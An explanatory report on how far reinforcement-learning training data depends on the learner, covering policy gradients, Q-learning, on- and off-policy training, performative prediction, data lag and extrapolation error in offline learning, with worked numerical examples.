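# From offline to on-policy reinforcement learning: how far training data depends on the learner

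## Reinforcement learning, its training data, and two kinds of optimization

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Atari video games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve language models. It differs from most other machine learning in where the training data comes from. An image classifier trains on pictures that people gathered beforehand, and nothing it does during training changes them. A game-playing program usually trains on its own games, so a program that plays differently gets different data. The learner dependence of the data is how much the data would have differed if the learner had been different. It varies widely between designs, and it bears on the more philosophical question of what kind of optimization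 training is.

### Policies, rewards and values

Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers in the neural network that computes this probability. For an Atari game, $s$ is the last few screen images and $a$ is a joystick move. For a language model, $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next word or piece of a word. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, such as a complete game or answer, together with its reward.

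Rewards can arrive up to thousands of time steps after the actions that earned them, according to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). Many methods therefore add up all the rewards that follow an action, but shrink the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which creates a mild preference for earning rewards sooner.

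A value function estimates future discounted reward. The most important one here is the Q function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following a stated policy. Value depends on the policy as well as the situation, so the same chess position is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner.

### The policy gradient

There are two basic ways to use rollouts to improve a policy. The more direct one adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected total reward, $J(\theta)$. This requires the gradient $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, the direction in which a small change in $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest.

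At first sight this looks hard, because $\theta$ appears nowhere in the reward. It only affects which rollouts occur. Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy produces rollout $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of that rollout. Then $J(\theta)$ is the average of $R(\tau)$ weighted by $p_\theta(\tau)$. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient of that average into another average over rollouts. The logarithm of $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a sum with one term for the starting situation, one for each action, and one for each response of the environment. Only the action terms contain $\theta$, so the rest drop out, and what remains is

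$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}$ is the average over rollouts that the current policy produces, $t$ counts the steps of a rollout, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the parameter change that makes the action taken at step $t$ more likely. The update is the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. The algorithm works without the rules of the environment. It runs the policy, averages the bracket over a batch of rollouts and moves $\theta$ a small step in that direction. The Stanford CS 224R lecture slides *Policy Gradients* describe this gradient as the gradient for imitating the rollouts, weighted by their reward.

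Two refinements are standard. The first is to weight each action only by the rewards that come after it, since it cannot affect earlier ones. The second is to subtract a constant, called the baseline, from the reward, which does not change the expected gradient. If the baseline is the average reward, actions from below-average rollouts become less likely, rather than just increasing in probability by less, and the gradient estimates are usually less noisy.

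Learning still depends on what the policy happened to do. Stanford CS 224R illustrates this with a simulated humanoid whose reward is its forward velocity. In a batch of five attempts, the humanoid falls backward, falls forward, stands still, takes a small step before falling backward, and takes a big step back followed by a small one forward. The gradient from this batch encourages falling forward, but it can't reinforce steady walking because none of the attempts include it.

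The subscript $\tau \sim p_\theta$ restricts the formula to data sampled from the current policy. Suppose a policy makes a single choice between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0.5, and picks each half the time. One parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes A more likely (for the standard logistic form, $\nabla \log \pi$ is then $0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B). On the policy's own data, the average update is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, which favours A. If the data instead come from another policy that picks A only a tenth of the time, the average becomes $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.175$. The update then favours the worse action because B appears so often in the data. Corrections for this exist, but the uncorrected formula requires fresh data from the current policy after every gradient step.

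### Q-learning

The other basic method learns the Q function and gets a policy from it by taking, in each situation, the action with the highest estimated value. Such a policy is called greedy. Suppose the system took action $a$ in situation $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in situation $s'$. Q-learning then makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big],$$

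where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1 and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest current estimate among the actions $a'$ available next. The quantity $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target, and the update moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 4, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, then the target is 4.6 and the new estimate is 3.3.

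The target is called bootstrapped because it is partly an estimate. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and trained it to reduce the squared difference between its output and such a target. They pointed out that these targets depend on the network's weights, whereas the targets in ordinary supervised learning are fixed before training begins. A Q-learner therefore influences its training targets regardless of which situations it visits. Two Q-networks given the same recorded transition will generally compute different targets.

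In exchange, Q-learning depends much less on which policy chose the actions in its data. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ contains the environment's response to $a$, which doesn't depend on the policy that chose $a$. The maximum over next actions then estimates the value of the best continuation, whichever action was actually taken next. The data must still contain the relevant situations and actions.

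### On-policy, off-policy, online, offline

A method is on-policy if it trains on data sampled from the current learner policy, as the plain policy gradient does. It is off-policy if it can train on data from any other policy, including older versions of the learner, as Q-learning can. For the off-policy case, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the standard terms "target policy" for the learner policy and "behaviour policy" for the policy that generated the data. It describes on-policy methods as simpler and generally more reliable. Off-policy methods can be less stable, but they can learn from human demonstrators or a hand-written controller.

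The distinction between online and offline training is a separate one, based on whether any new data arrives. Stanford CS 224R defines offline training as using only an existing dataset, with no new data from the learned policy, and online training as using new data from that policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) also treats the two distinctions as separate dimensions, but uses "online" to mean that the algorithm trains on data in the order in which it becomes available. By that definition, the Atari system of Mnih and colleagues is a mixture, since it collects experience as it goes but also stores it and samples from the store. By the Stanford definition, the system is online because the current network keeps playing and producing new data. The Stanford definition is more useful when the question is what produced the data.

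In most off-policy training, the behaviour policy changes as the learner trains, though people often assume it is fixed, as it is in offline reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call "off-policy" an umbrella term and note that off-policy algorithms often keep collecting data as they learn. In Q-learning, the behaviour policy can be nearly identical to the target policy, apart from an occasional exploratory action (*Online Off-policy Prediction*, 2018).

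In the Atari experiments, the behaviour policy was close to the greedy policy being learned for most of training. It was $\epsilon$-greedy, which means that it took a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action that the current network rated highest. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it at 0.1 for the rest of a ten-million-frame run. The games had between 4 and 18 valid actions, and a random draw sometimes picks the top-rated one, so for most of training between 90.6 and 92.5 per cent of the choices were the ones the current network preferred. Each time the network changed its preferences, the behaviour policy changed too. The method is still off-policy, because it learns the value of the greedy policy from play that is not quite greedy, and because much of the stored play comes from earlier versions of the network.

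Levine and colleagues use a generic Q-learning recipe to show how off-policy and offline reinforcement learning are related. In each round, the algorithm collects $S$ new transitions, adds them to a store and takes $G$ gradient steps on samples from the store. With $S = 1$, $G = 1$ and a store that holds a single transition, this is classic Q-learning. With $S = 0$ and a store filled in advance, it is offline reinforcement learning. The update rule is the same in both cases, though it may not work when $S = 0$. An older name for offline reinforcement learning, "batch" reinforcement learning, is ambiguous because it can also refer to methods that gather a fresh batch in every round. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the word for that reason.

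The remaining combination, on-policy and offline, barely exists. If the dataset comes from the learner's starting policy, the first gradient step is on-policy. That step changes the policy, so the same data is off-policy afterward.

### Selection and steering

*Selection vs Control*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski, argues that people use the word "optimization" for two quite different types of thing. "Steering" is a plainer word for what Demski calls control, and it avoids confusion with the many other uses of that term.

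Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tends to keep the better versions, more strictly as it runs. The algorithm can construct any candidate in its search space and gets direct feedback on each one. A candidate's quality does not depend on earlier attempts, and only the final output counts. His example of steering is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. It gets partial feedback from its sensors on the way, and each adjustment affects both the outcome and the options left for the next adjustment. The missile can be said to hit a small target out of many possibilities, but the other flights are only counterfactual.

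Selection and steering are often combined, with one used inside the other. A chess program steers because it has to play a single game well, move by move, but it selects each move by searching through many candidates. Conversely, a clever search has to choose what to evaluate next with limited resources, which Demski regards as a steering problem within the search.

Demski tries several ways to distinguish selection from control and is not fully satisfied with any. One is the quality of feedback. If evaluating a candidate takes no effort, one can check them all and take the best. As the effort grows toward infinity, filtering becomes impossible, and one must produce a single good candidate by skill, as the missile does. This criterion is appealing but misclassifies familiar cases. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, has noisy feedback because each small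 step reduces the error on a random sample of data, yet Demski places it firmly with selection. A thermostat with perfect information about the room temperature is still a controller.

Another candidate for the distinction between selection and steering is whether earlier choices affect later ones. In selection, every option stays available, and looking at one now does not change how good another will be later. In steering, earlier choices can change how good later ones are, as in Demski's example of reinforcement learning, or remove options altogether, as in a game. Demski still counts local search as selection. It considers only small modifications of its current candidate, so its past might seem to matter, but the other options remain available and the algorithm just considers fewer of them. Demski also mentions searches whose objective depends on the choices made during the search, but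 treats them as odd cases in decision theory and sets them aside, writing, "This doesn't seem that interesting for our purposes here."

The multi-armed bandit is a harder case for this criterion. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and must decide which to play. Pulling one lever doesn't change the payout rates of the others. Demski still counts the problem as steering, because the gambler really receives each payout, so every experiment affects the gambler's winnings.

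That suggests a third criterion, whether the process is offline or online. In Demski's sense, only the end result matters in an offline process, while each outcome along the way counts in an online one. Murphy makes the same distinction between two versions of the bandit problem, which use identical machines. In the standard version, the goal is to maximize the sum of the rewards. In best-arm identification, the player has a fixed number of trials, and only the quality of the arm finally chosen counts. Demski thinks this is the best of the definitions, but finds a counterexample in natural selection, which is clearly selection even though it looks much more like an online process than an offline one.

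Demski uses "offline" to describe which results count, whereas in offline reinforcement learning the word describes whether new data comes in. Suppose a laboratory trains a robot policy in simulation, with fresh on-policy data after every update, and then deploys only the last version. Its algorithm is online in the Stanford sense but offline in Demski's. Demski remarks that people often use reinforcement learning this way to produce an effective agent, although the field developed around systems that have to do well while they learn.

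Demski's last suggestion is that the difference between selection and steering lies in how we analyze a system. On this view, we call it selection when we describe its internal workings as a space of options, trials and an evaluation, and steering when we ask from the outside how well it does. Either description can fit either kind of system. For example, someone who asks how a trained network will perform on new data is judging a selection process from the outside, by its single output. A game-playing program should be analyzed both ways. At the end of the essay, Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about the matter.

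For training on self-generated data, the criterion that matters is whether choices change later choices, and the answer depends on whose choices are considered. Within a rollout, the policy's choices do affect its later ones, since a move in a game determines which positions come next. A second process, outside the rollouts, adjusts $\theta$. If that process is just gradient descent, it counts as selection in Demski's classification. Murphy describes gradient descent as a sequence of decisions too, but each decision is a query to an unknown function, and the queries don't change the function.

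Part of this carries over to reinforcement learning. As long as the environment and the reward rule do not change, $J(\theta)$ is a fixed function that assigns one number to each setting of the parameters, regardless of how training got there. But the training algorithm has no direct access to $J$. It learns from rollouts, which depend partly on the current $\theta$. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an on-policy learner whose current policy favors moving left, so its training samples come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. If the policy switches to favoring right, the samples come mostly from the right. They warn that such feedback loops can leave the parameters stuck in a poor local minimum or make them diverge. In Q-learning the targets also shift, so each step reduces a different loss. This is close to the case that Demski set aside, and it raises the question of whether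 training is still a search over a fixed landscape when the learner produces its own data.

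## Measuring how far training data depends on the learner

Every training update involves two sets of parameters: the ones it changes, and the ones that produced the data. They may be the same, but often they are not. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, write the expected update as a function of both:

$$H(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\phi}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta,\phi)\big].$$

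Here $z$ is a piece of training data, $p_\phi$ is the distribution of data that the policy with parameters $\phi$ produces, and $\ell$ is the quantity that training is meant to increase, such as the reward times the log-probability of the actions. Offline training holds $\phi$ fixed for the whole run. Stale training sets $\phi$ to $\theta_{t-k}$, the learner's parameters from $k$ updates before update $t$. On-policy training sets $\phi = \theta$.

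Take again the policy that chooses between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0.5. Write $p_\theta$ for the learner's probability of choosing A and $p_\phi$ for the behaviour policy's. Without any correction for the source of the data, the expected update is

$$H(\theta,\phi) = p_\phi(1-p_\theta) - 0.5\,(1-p_\phi)\,p_\theta .$$

On-policy, this simplifies to $0.5\,p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$, which is positive for any policy that mixes the two actions, so the probability of A climbs towards 1. If the data instead come from a fixed policy that picks A 10 per cent of the time, the update is $0.1 - 0.55\,p_\theta$. It reaches zero at $p_\theta = 0.18$, so training stops with a policy that picks the worse action 82 per cent of the time. Collecting a new dataset with that policy and training to the end again raises the probability of A to 31 per cent, and repeating this raises it to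 47 and then 64 per cent. Only $\phi$ differs between these cases, as the rewards and the update rule are the same.

The parameters $\phi$ determine which data appear and can also affect how much weight each item gets. Song and colleagues study GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which a language model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A correct answer gets a weight of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, but 1 if four of the eight are correct. So two versions of a model can write the same correct answer and still cause different updates. Song and colleagues bound the effect on the data and the effect on the weights separately, and both bounds grow in proportion to the distance between $\theta$ and $\phi$.

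They also note that the on-policy field $H(\theta,\theta)$ need not be the gradient of any fixed objective. When $\phi$ is fixed, every training step increases the same objective, the average of $\ell$ over one data distribution. When $\phi$ changes with $\theta$, the objective changes slightly at each step, and there may be no single objective whose gradient all the steps follow. The idealized policy gradient does have one, $J(\theta)$, though practical versions may not.

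The on-policy update may not be the gradient of any function, as a small example shows. A learner with two parameters tries to match the average of its data, and parameters $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ produce data with average $(-0.5\,\phi_2,\ 0.5\,\phi_1)$. On-policy, the learner's own parameters $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ produce the data, so the update is $(-\theta_1 - 0.5\,\theta_2,\ 0.5\,\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, and the parameters spiral in to zero. If this update were a gradient, the effect of $\theta_2$ on the first component would equal the effect of $\theta_1$ on the second, but the two effects are $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

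### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies the same structure in supervised learning. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues base their theory on the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution of data that results from using it. The map does not change over time, so using the same model twice gives the same distribution. They note that reinforcement learning fits this description, since the policy determines the distribution of situations and actions.

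Let $L(\theta,\phi)$ be the average loss of model $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$. (Perdomo and colleagues write the source of the data first. The order here matches $H$.) Since training lowers a loss, $H(\theta,\phi) = -\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\phi)$. There are now two notions of a good model:

- A model $\theta$ is stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that $\theta$ produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
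- A model is optimal if it minimizes $L(\theta,\theta)$, the loss of each model on its own data.

Their biased-coin example shows the difference. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$ and is scored by squared error. Here $\mu$ sets the part of the coin's bias that doesn't depend on the model, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the model's prediction shifts the probability of heads.

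Let $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A model that does not account for the reaction has $\theta = \mu = 0.2$ and predicts 70 per cent heads when $X = 1$. Once the model is in use, the coin lands heads 72 per cent of the time. Retraining on the new data gives $\theta = 0.22$, which shifts the coin again, and the next retraining gives 0.222. The process converges to the stable point, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.222\ldots$, where the prediction matches the frequency it produces.

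The optimal model is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.25$. It predicts heads with probability 75 per cent, but the coin lands heads only 72.5 per cent of the time. Its average loss is still lower than the stable point's (0.2000 against 0.2006), because it makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. Retraining misses this gain because each round treats the coin's current bias as fixed.

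Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when retraining converges. They call the distribution map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert \quad\text{for all } \theta,\theta'.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $\varepsilon$ limits how much a small change in the model can change the data. Two more constants describe the loss. It curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ as the parameters change, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change. One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a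 unique stable point. In the coin example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the factor is $\varepsilon$, and each round removes nine tenths of the remaining error.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose a model predicts $\theta$, and the outcome is 0 whenever $\theta \ge \tfrac12$ and 1 whenever $\theta < \tfrac12$. No stable point exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the loss is only linear in $\theta$, retraining can oscillate forever even when the data react arbitrarily weakly to the model.

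The threshold is a worst-case guarantee, however, so training can still converge on particular problems that don't meet it. Perdomo and colleagues also tried repeated gradient descent, which takes one step per round, in a credit-scoring simulation with 18,357 loan applicants who adjust some of their features to look safer. None of their settings met the sufficient condition they had proved for this method, but the runs in which applicants reacted less strongly still converged. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses do not curve upwards everywhere. The theory can still describe the feedback in their training, but it doesn't guarantee where that feedback leads.

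### Fixed data dilutes dependence and lag delays it

In Perdomo and colleagues' setup, all the data comes from the latest model. The calculations below use a little algebra to extend the coin example to other designs, and are original to this report.

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed model with $\theta = 0$. The coin's average bias in the training data is then $\mu + \varepsilon\alpha\theta$, and retraining settles at

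$$\theta = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ this is 0.211, about halfway between 0.2, the value for a learner with no influence on its data, and 0.222, the value for a learner that produces all of it. The fixed data weakens the feedback no matter how many rounds of training follow.

Now suppose all the data come from an older version of the learner, $k$ rounds behind the current one. Each round of retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_{t-k}$. At the endpoint all recent versions are equal, so it does not matter which of them produced the data. The solution is again $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.222$, but the learner approaches it more slowly. Starting from zero, a learner with fresh data goes through 0.2, 0.22 and 0.222, while one with a lag of one round goes through 0.2, 0.2, 0.22, 0.22, 0.222 and 0.222. Data from a mixture of older versions also lead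 to the same solution, as long as every version in the mixture is eventually replaced by newer ones.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) proves a general version of the dilution result. If only a share $\alpha$ of the data depends on the model, the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ shrinks to $\alpha\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. (The paper uses $\alpha$ for the outside share, so its formulas have $1-\alpha$ where this one has $\alpha$.) When half the data comes from outside, the reaction to the model can therefore be twice as strong for the same factor.

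This benefit depends on the outside data staying the same. Lee and Zrnic simulated a mix of borrowers who respond to a credit model and borrowers who don't. When the second group's distribution was fixed, increasing that group's share brought the learner closer to the stable models, measured by its accumulated extra loss. When they redrew that distribution at random every round, increasing the share had the opposite effect, because the learner's target then moved for reasons unrelated to the learner. Data that doesn't come from the learner can still change during training, for instance if other people or other models keep adding to it.

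Lag is harmless in the coin example because the coin has a single endpoint. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that in general there can be more than one stable point. Under repeated retraining, the two-action policy has two stable points, always picking A and always picking B. A policy that never picks A gets no data about A, so nothing moves it away from B.

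When training has several possible endpoints, lag in the data can change which one the learner reaches. In a made-up example, a model above 0.5 produces data that pull the learner towards 1, a model below 0.5 produces data that pull it towards 0, and each update moves the learner a tenth of the remaining distance. The learner has been at 0.4 for a while when an unusual batch lifts it to 0.52. With fresh data, it moves to 0.568 on the next update and eventually converges to 1. If the data are two updates old, the next two batches still come from versions at 0.4 and pull the learner back to 0.421. The batch from the version at 0.52 then lifts it to 0.479, which is still below 0.5. All later data come from versions below 0.5, so the learner converges to 0.

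In this case, fixed data can eliminate the upper endpoint entirely. If 60% of the data come from a fixed source that pulls towards 0, even a learner above 0.5 has a target of 0.4, so the learner goes to 0 from any starting point.

### How often to refresh the data

A designer who wants the data to come from the learner still has to choose how often to replace the model that produces it. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compared two schedules. Greedy deployment takes a gradient step on a single example, then puts the updated model into use. Lazy deployment takes many steps on data from the deployed model before replacing it. In reinforcement learning, greedy deployment resembles on-policy sampling, while lazy deployment resembles collecting a large batch with a frozen policy and training on it for a while.

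If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, both schedules converge to the same stable point. Under greedy deployment, the data shift with every step, which reduces the effective curvature of the problem from $\gamma$ to $\gamma - \varepsilon\beta$. This has little effect when the data react weakly to the learner, but near the threshold almost no curvature remains, so convergence is slow. Lazy deployment avoids this because it trains on a fixed distribution between replacements, which works equally well however strongly the data react. It also needs far fewer replacements to reach a given accuracy, but it uses more examples.

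The experiments agree with this analysis. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had a learner estimate the mean of a distribution that shifts with the estimate. Greedy deployment did better when the shift was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. In the credit-scoring simulation, where $\gamma/\beta$ was about 0.01, greedy deployment did better at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Lazy deployment did clearly better at $\varepsilon = 100$, which is far outside the range where either method has a guarantee.

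So freezing the source of the data for a while can help even if the aim is for $\theta$ and $\phi$ to agree in the end. This may not carry over to language models, because Song and colleagues found that GRPO needs a lower learning rate to remain stable when the intervals between refreshes are longer. A plausible reason for the difference is that the squared error of a prediction means the same thing on any dataset, whereas GRPO's objective approximates the reward well only while the learner remains close to the policy that generated the answers.

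Until recently, nearly all guarantees of stability required the data to react weakly and smoothly to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removed that requirement by proving stability for a mixture of models instead of a single model. The mixture picks one of the models $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_T$ from the training run at random each time. The theorem applies to algorithms with low regret, such as standard gradient descent on convex losses. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. For any distribution map, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret divided by $T$, which goes to zero as training continues.

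The proof uses the fact that low regret holds even when an adversary picks each loss after seeing the learner's model. A population that reacts to the model is no worse than such an adversary. The only remaining gap is between the losses on the sampled data and their expected values, and it averages out. The argument also works if the data depend on the whole history of models, so it would cover data from older versions.

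Allowing mixtures changes what one can compute. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, so in general it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. The earlier example with a jump at $\tfrac12$ has no single stable model. The learner's predictions oscillate if it retrains on only the latest data, but they converge to the optimal value, $\tfrac12$, if it retrains on all the data so far.

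The theorem is weaker for reinforcement learning than it may sound. People usually keep the last network from a training run rather than picking one at random from the whole history. Low regret is also hard to guarantee for neural networks. A stable mixture only has to beat every alternative on the data it produced itself, and another policy might have visited better situations and collected better data. Farina and Perdomo mention known worst cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss on its own data. They leave open whether their approach extends to lazy gradient descent.

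### Four questions about a design

These results suggest four separate questions to ask about any training design. What share of the data comes from the learner? How old is that data? How strongly would a change in $\theta$ affect it? And does the update account for that effect?

Calling one design "more on-policy" than another can hide how old the data is and how much the learner influences where it ends up. In the coin example, a learner that trains only on its own data from a thousand rounds ago eventually reaches 0.222. If a tenth of the data is the learner's own and fresh, and the rest is fixed, it stops at 0.202. The first learner uses much older data but has much more influence over where it ends up.

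How sharply the data change with the learner depends on the policy and the task. A greedy policy, as in Q-learning, can switch completely from one action to another when two value estimates are nearly tied and one moves slightly. This is a jump like the one at $\tfrac12$, and no finite $\varepsilon$ describes it. A policy that assigns smoothly varying probabilities to its actions responds more gradually. Long rollouts amplify even small differences between policies. If two policies have a 1 per cent chance of choosing differently at each step, they have a 63 per cent chance of differing at least once in a 100-step rollout, after which they may face different situations.

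The question of credit needs a bit of calculus. When a model's own data determine its loss, the effect of changing $\theta$ has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta,\theta) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{better fit to the data}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}}_{\text{change in the data}} \quad\text{at } \phi=\theta.$$

Retraining uses only the first part. At the coin's stable point that part is zero, but the second is $-2\varepsilon\theta = -0.044$, so a larger $\theta$ would still lower the loss. An update that accounts for how the coin responds to $\theta$ includes both parts and continues to $\theta = 0.25$.

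The second part is usually hard to calculate, because a bank has no formula for how its customers will react. Lee and Zrnic analyze methods that find it by trial. These methods deploy two slightly different models, measure the loss of each on the data it produces, and move towards the better one. In the coin example, $\theta = 0.21$ gives a loss of 0.2013 and $\theta = 0.23$ gives 0.2003, so the learner increases $\theta$. This can reach the optimum that retraining misses, but the guarantees get worse as the number of parameters grows, and a large network has billions.

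The policy gradient accounts for how the data change with $\theta$ without such trials. The reward of a given rollout does not depend on $\theta$, so the first part of the derivative is zero and the gradient of $J(\theta)$ comes entirely from the change in the data. The algorithm can estimate this gradient from the rollouts and the policy's action probabilities.

This is consistent with the definition of $H$, even though Song and colleagues hold the behaviour policy fixed when they differentiate, because the quantity inside $\ell$ contains the learner's probability for each action. Raising the probability of well-rewarded actions in a fixed batch is how the algorithm accounts for the rollouts that the new policy would produce. Q-learning has no counterpart to this. Each of its updates reduces an error on recorded transitions without accounting for how the new values will change which transitions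 the system records next.

The policy gradient accounts for how an update changes the policy's expected reward, but not for how it changes the data for later updates. Suppose the two-action policy picks A and B equally often, and a small batch contains one A and three Bs. Without a baseline, the average update from that batch is $-0.0625$, which makes A less likely even though A is better. A few more unlucky batches with large steps could bring the probability of A down to 1 per cent. A batch of 20 choices would then have an 82 per cent chance of containing no A at all, and the expected update towards A would be about 25 times smaller than at the start.

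## Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is typically a list of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from human drivers, a hand-written controller or an earlier version of the learner. The learner draws random batches from the list and makes a Q-learning update for each transition. After many passes, training ends and the learner outputs the greedy policy without having tested how it acts.

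Q-learning often fails badly on a fixed dataset, even though it can use actions that any policy chose. It fails because the maximum in the target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, ranges over all actions in $s'$, including ones that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Extrapolation error

A made-up game has two situations. In the first, the player can stop and receive a reward of 1, or go on to the second and receive nothing. In the second, turning left gives a reward of 0.5, turning right gives nothing, and either action ends the game. The dataset contains every action except turning right. The Q-table starts with a value of 3 for that action, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

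| Action | In the dataset? | Value after offline training | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Go on | yes | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| Turn left | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn right | no | 3 | 0 |

Training on this dataset never changes the estimated value of 3 for turning right, however long it continues, but that estimate enters the target for going on, which becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. The greedy policy therefore goes on, turns right and receives no reward, although the dataset contains an action worth 1.

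A learner that could play the game would correct this error in four rounds. With a step size of 0.5, the value of turning right would fall from 3 to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, which is below the value of turning left. In the fourth round the value of going on would drop to 0.9, and from then on the learner would stop immediately and collect 1.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for wrong value estimates of actions missing from the dataset. They proved that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset solves a different problem, in which each unseen action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. A neural network estimates the value of an unseen action by generalizing from the data, and the estimate can be too low or too high. Q-learning uses the highest estimate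 in each situation, so it tends to select overestimates. If a situation has four unseen actions, and each is independently overrated or underrated by 1 with equal chance, at least one is overrated in 15 cases out of 16.

Expert data can make the problem worse because they contain few mistakes, and so give little evidence that other actions are bad. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot on a million transitions from an expert policy. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose the actions that a Q-network rates highest. The robot quickly switched to actions the expert never took, the value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. The value estimates were also unstable when DDPG trained on a million transitions from a deliberately noisy training run, and when it trained on data that another learner was collecting at the time.

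Standard algorithms can still succeed on a fixed dataset. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) cites experiments in which they came close to online performance when they trained on another system's entire history of 50 million steps, which included data from many bad policies as well as good ones.

### Coverage

Coverage is how well a dataset contains what a policy of interest would do. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the dataset with that situation and action. The usual measure is the worst ratio between the two:

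$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If $\pi$ produced the data, $C(\pi)$ is about 1. If $\pi$ spends 10 per cent of its time on something that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, $C(\pi)$ is at least 100. If $\pi$ does anything that the dataset lacks, $C(\pi)$ is infinite.

Guarantees need coverage because different environments can produce the same dataset. Suppose a second version of the game produces the same dataset, but turning right actually gives a reward of 3. No algorithm can tell the two versions apart from the data. A policy that stops is optimal in the first version but falls 1.7 short of optimal in the second, while a policy that turns right falls 1 short in the first. Any guarantee of near-optimal play must therefore exclude one of the versions, and requiring $C$ to be finite for the best policy excludes the second.

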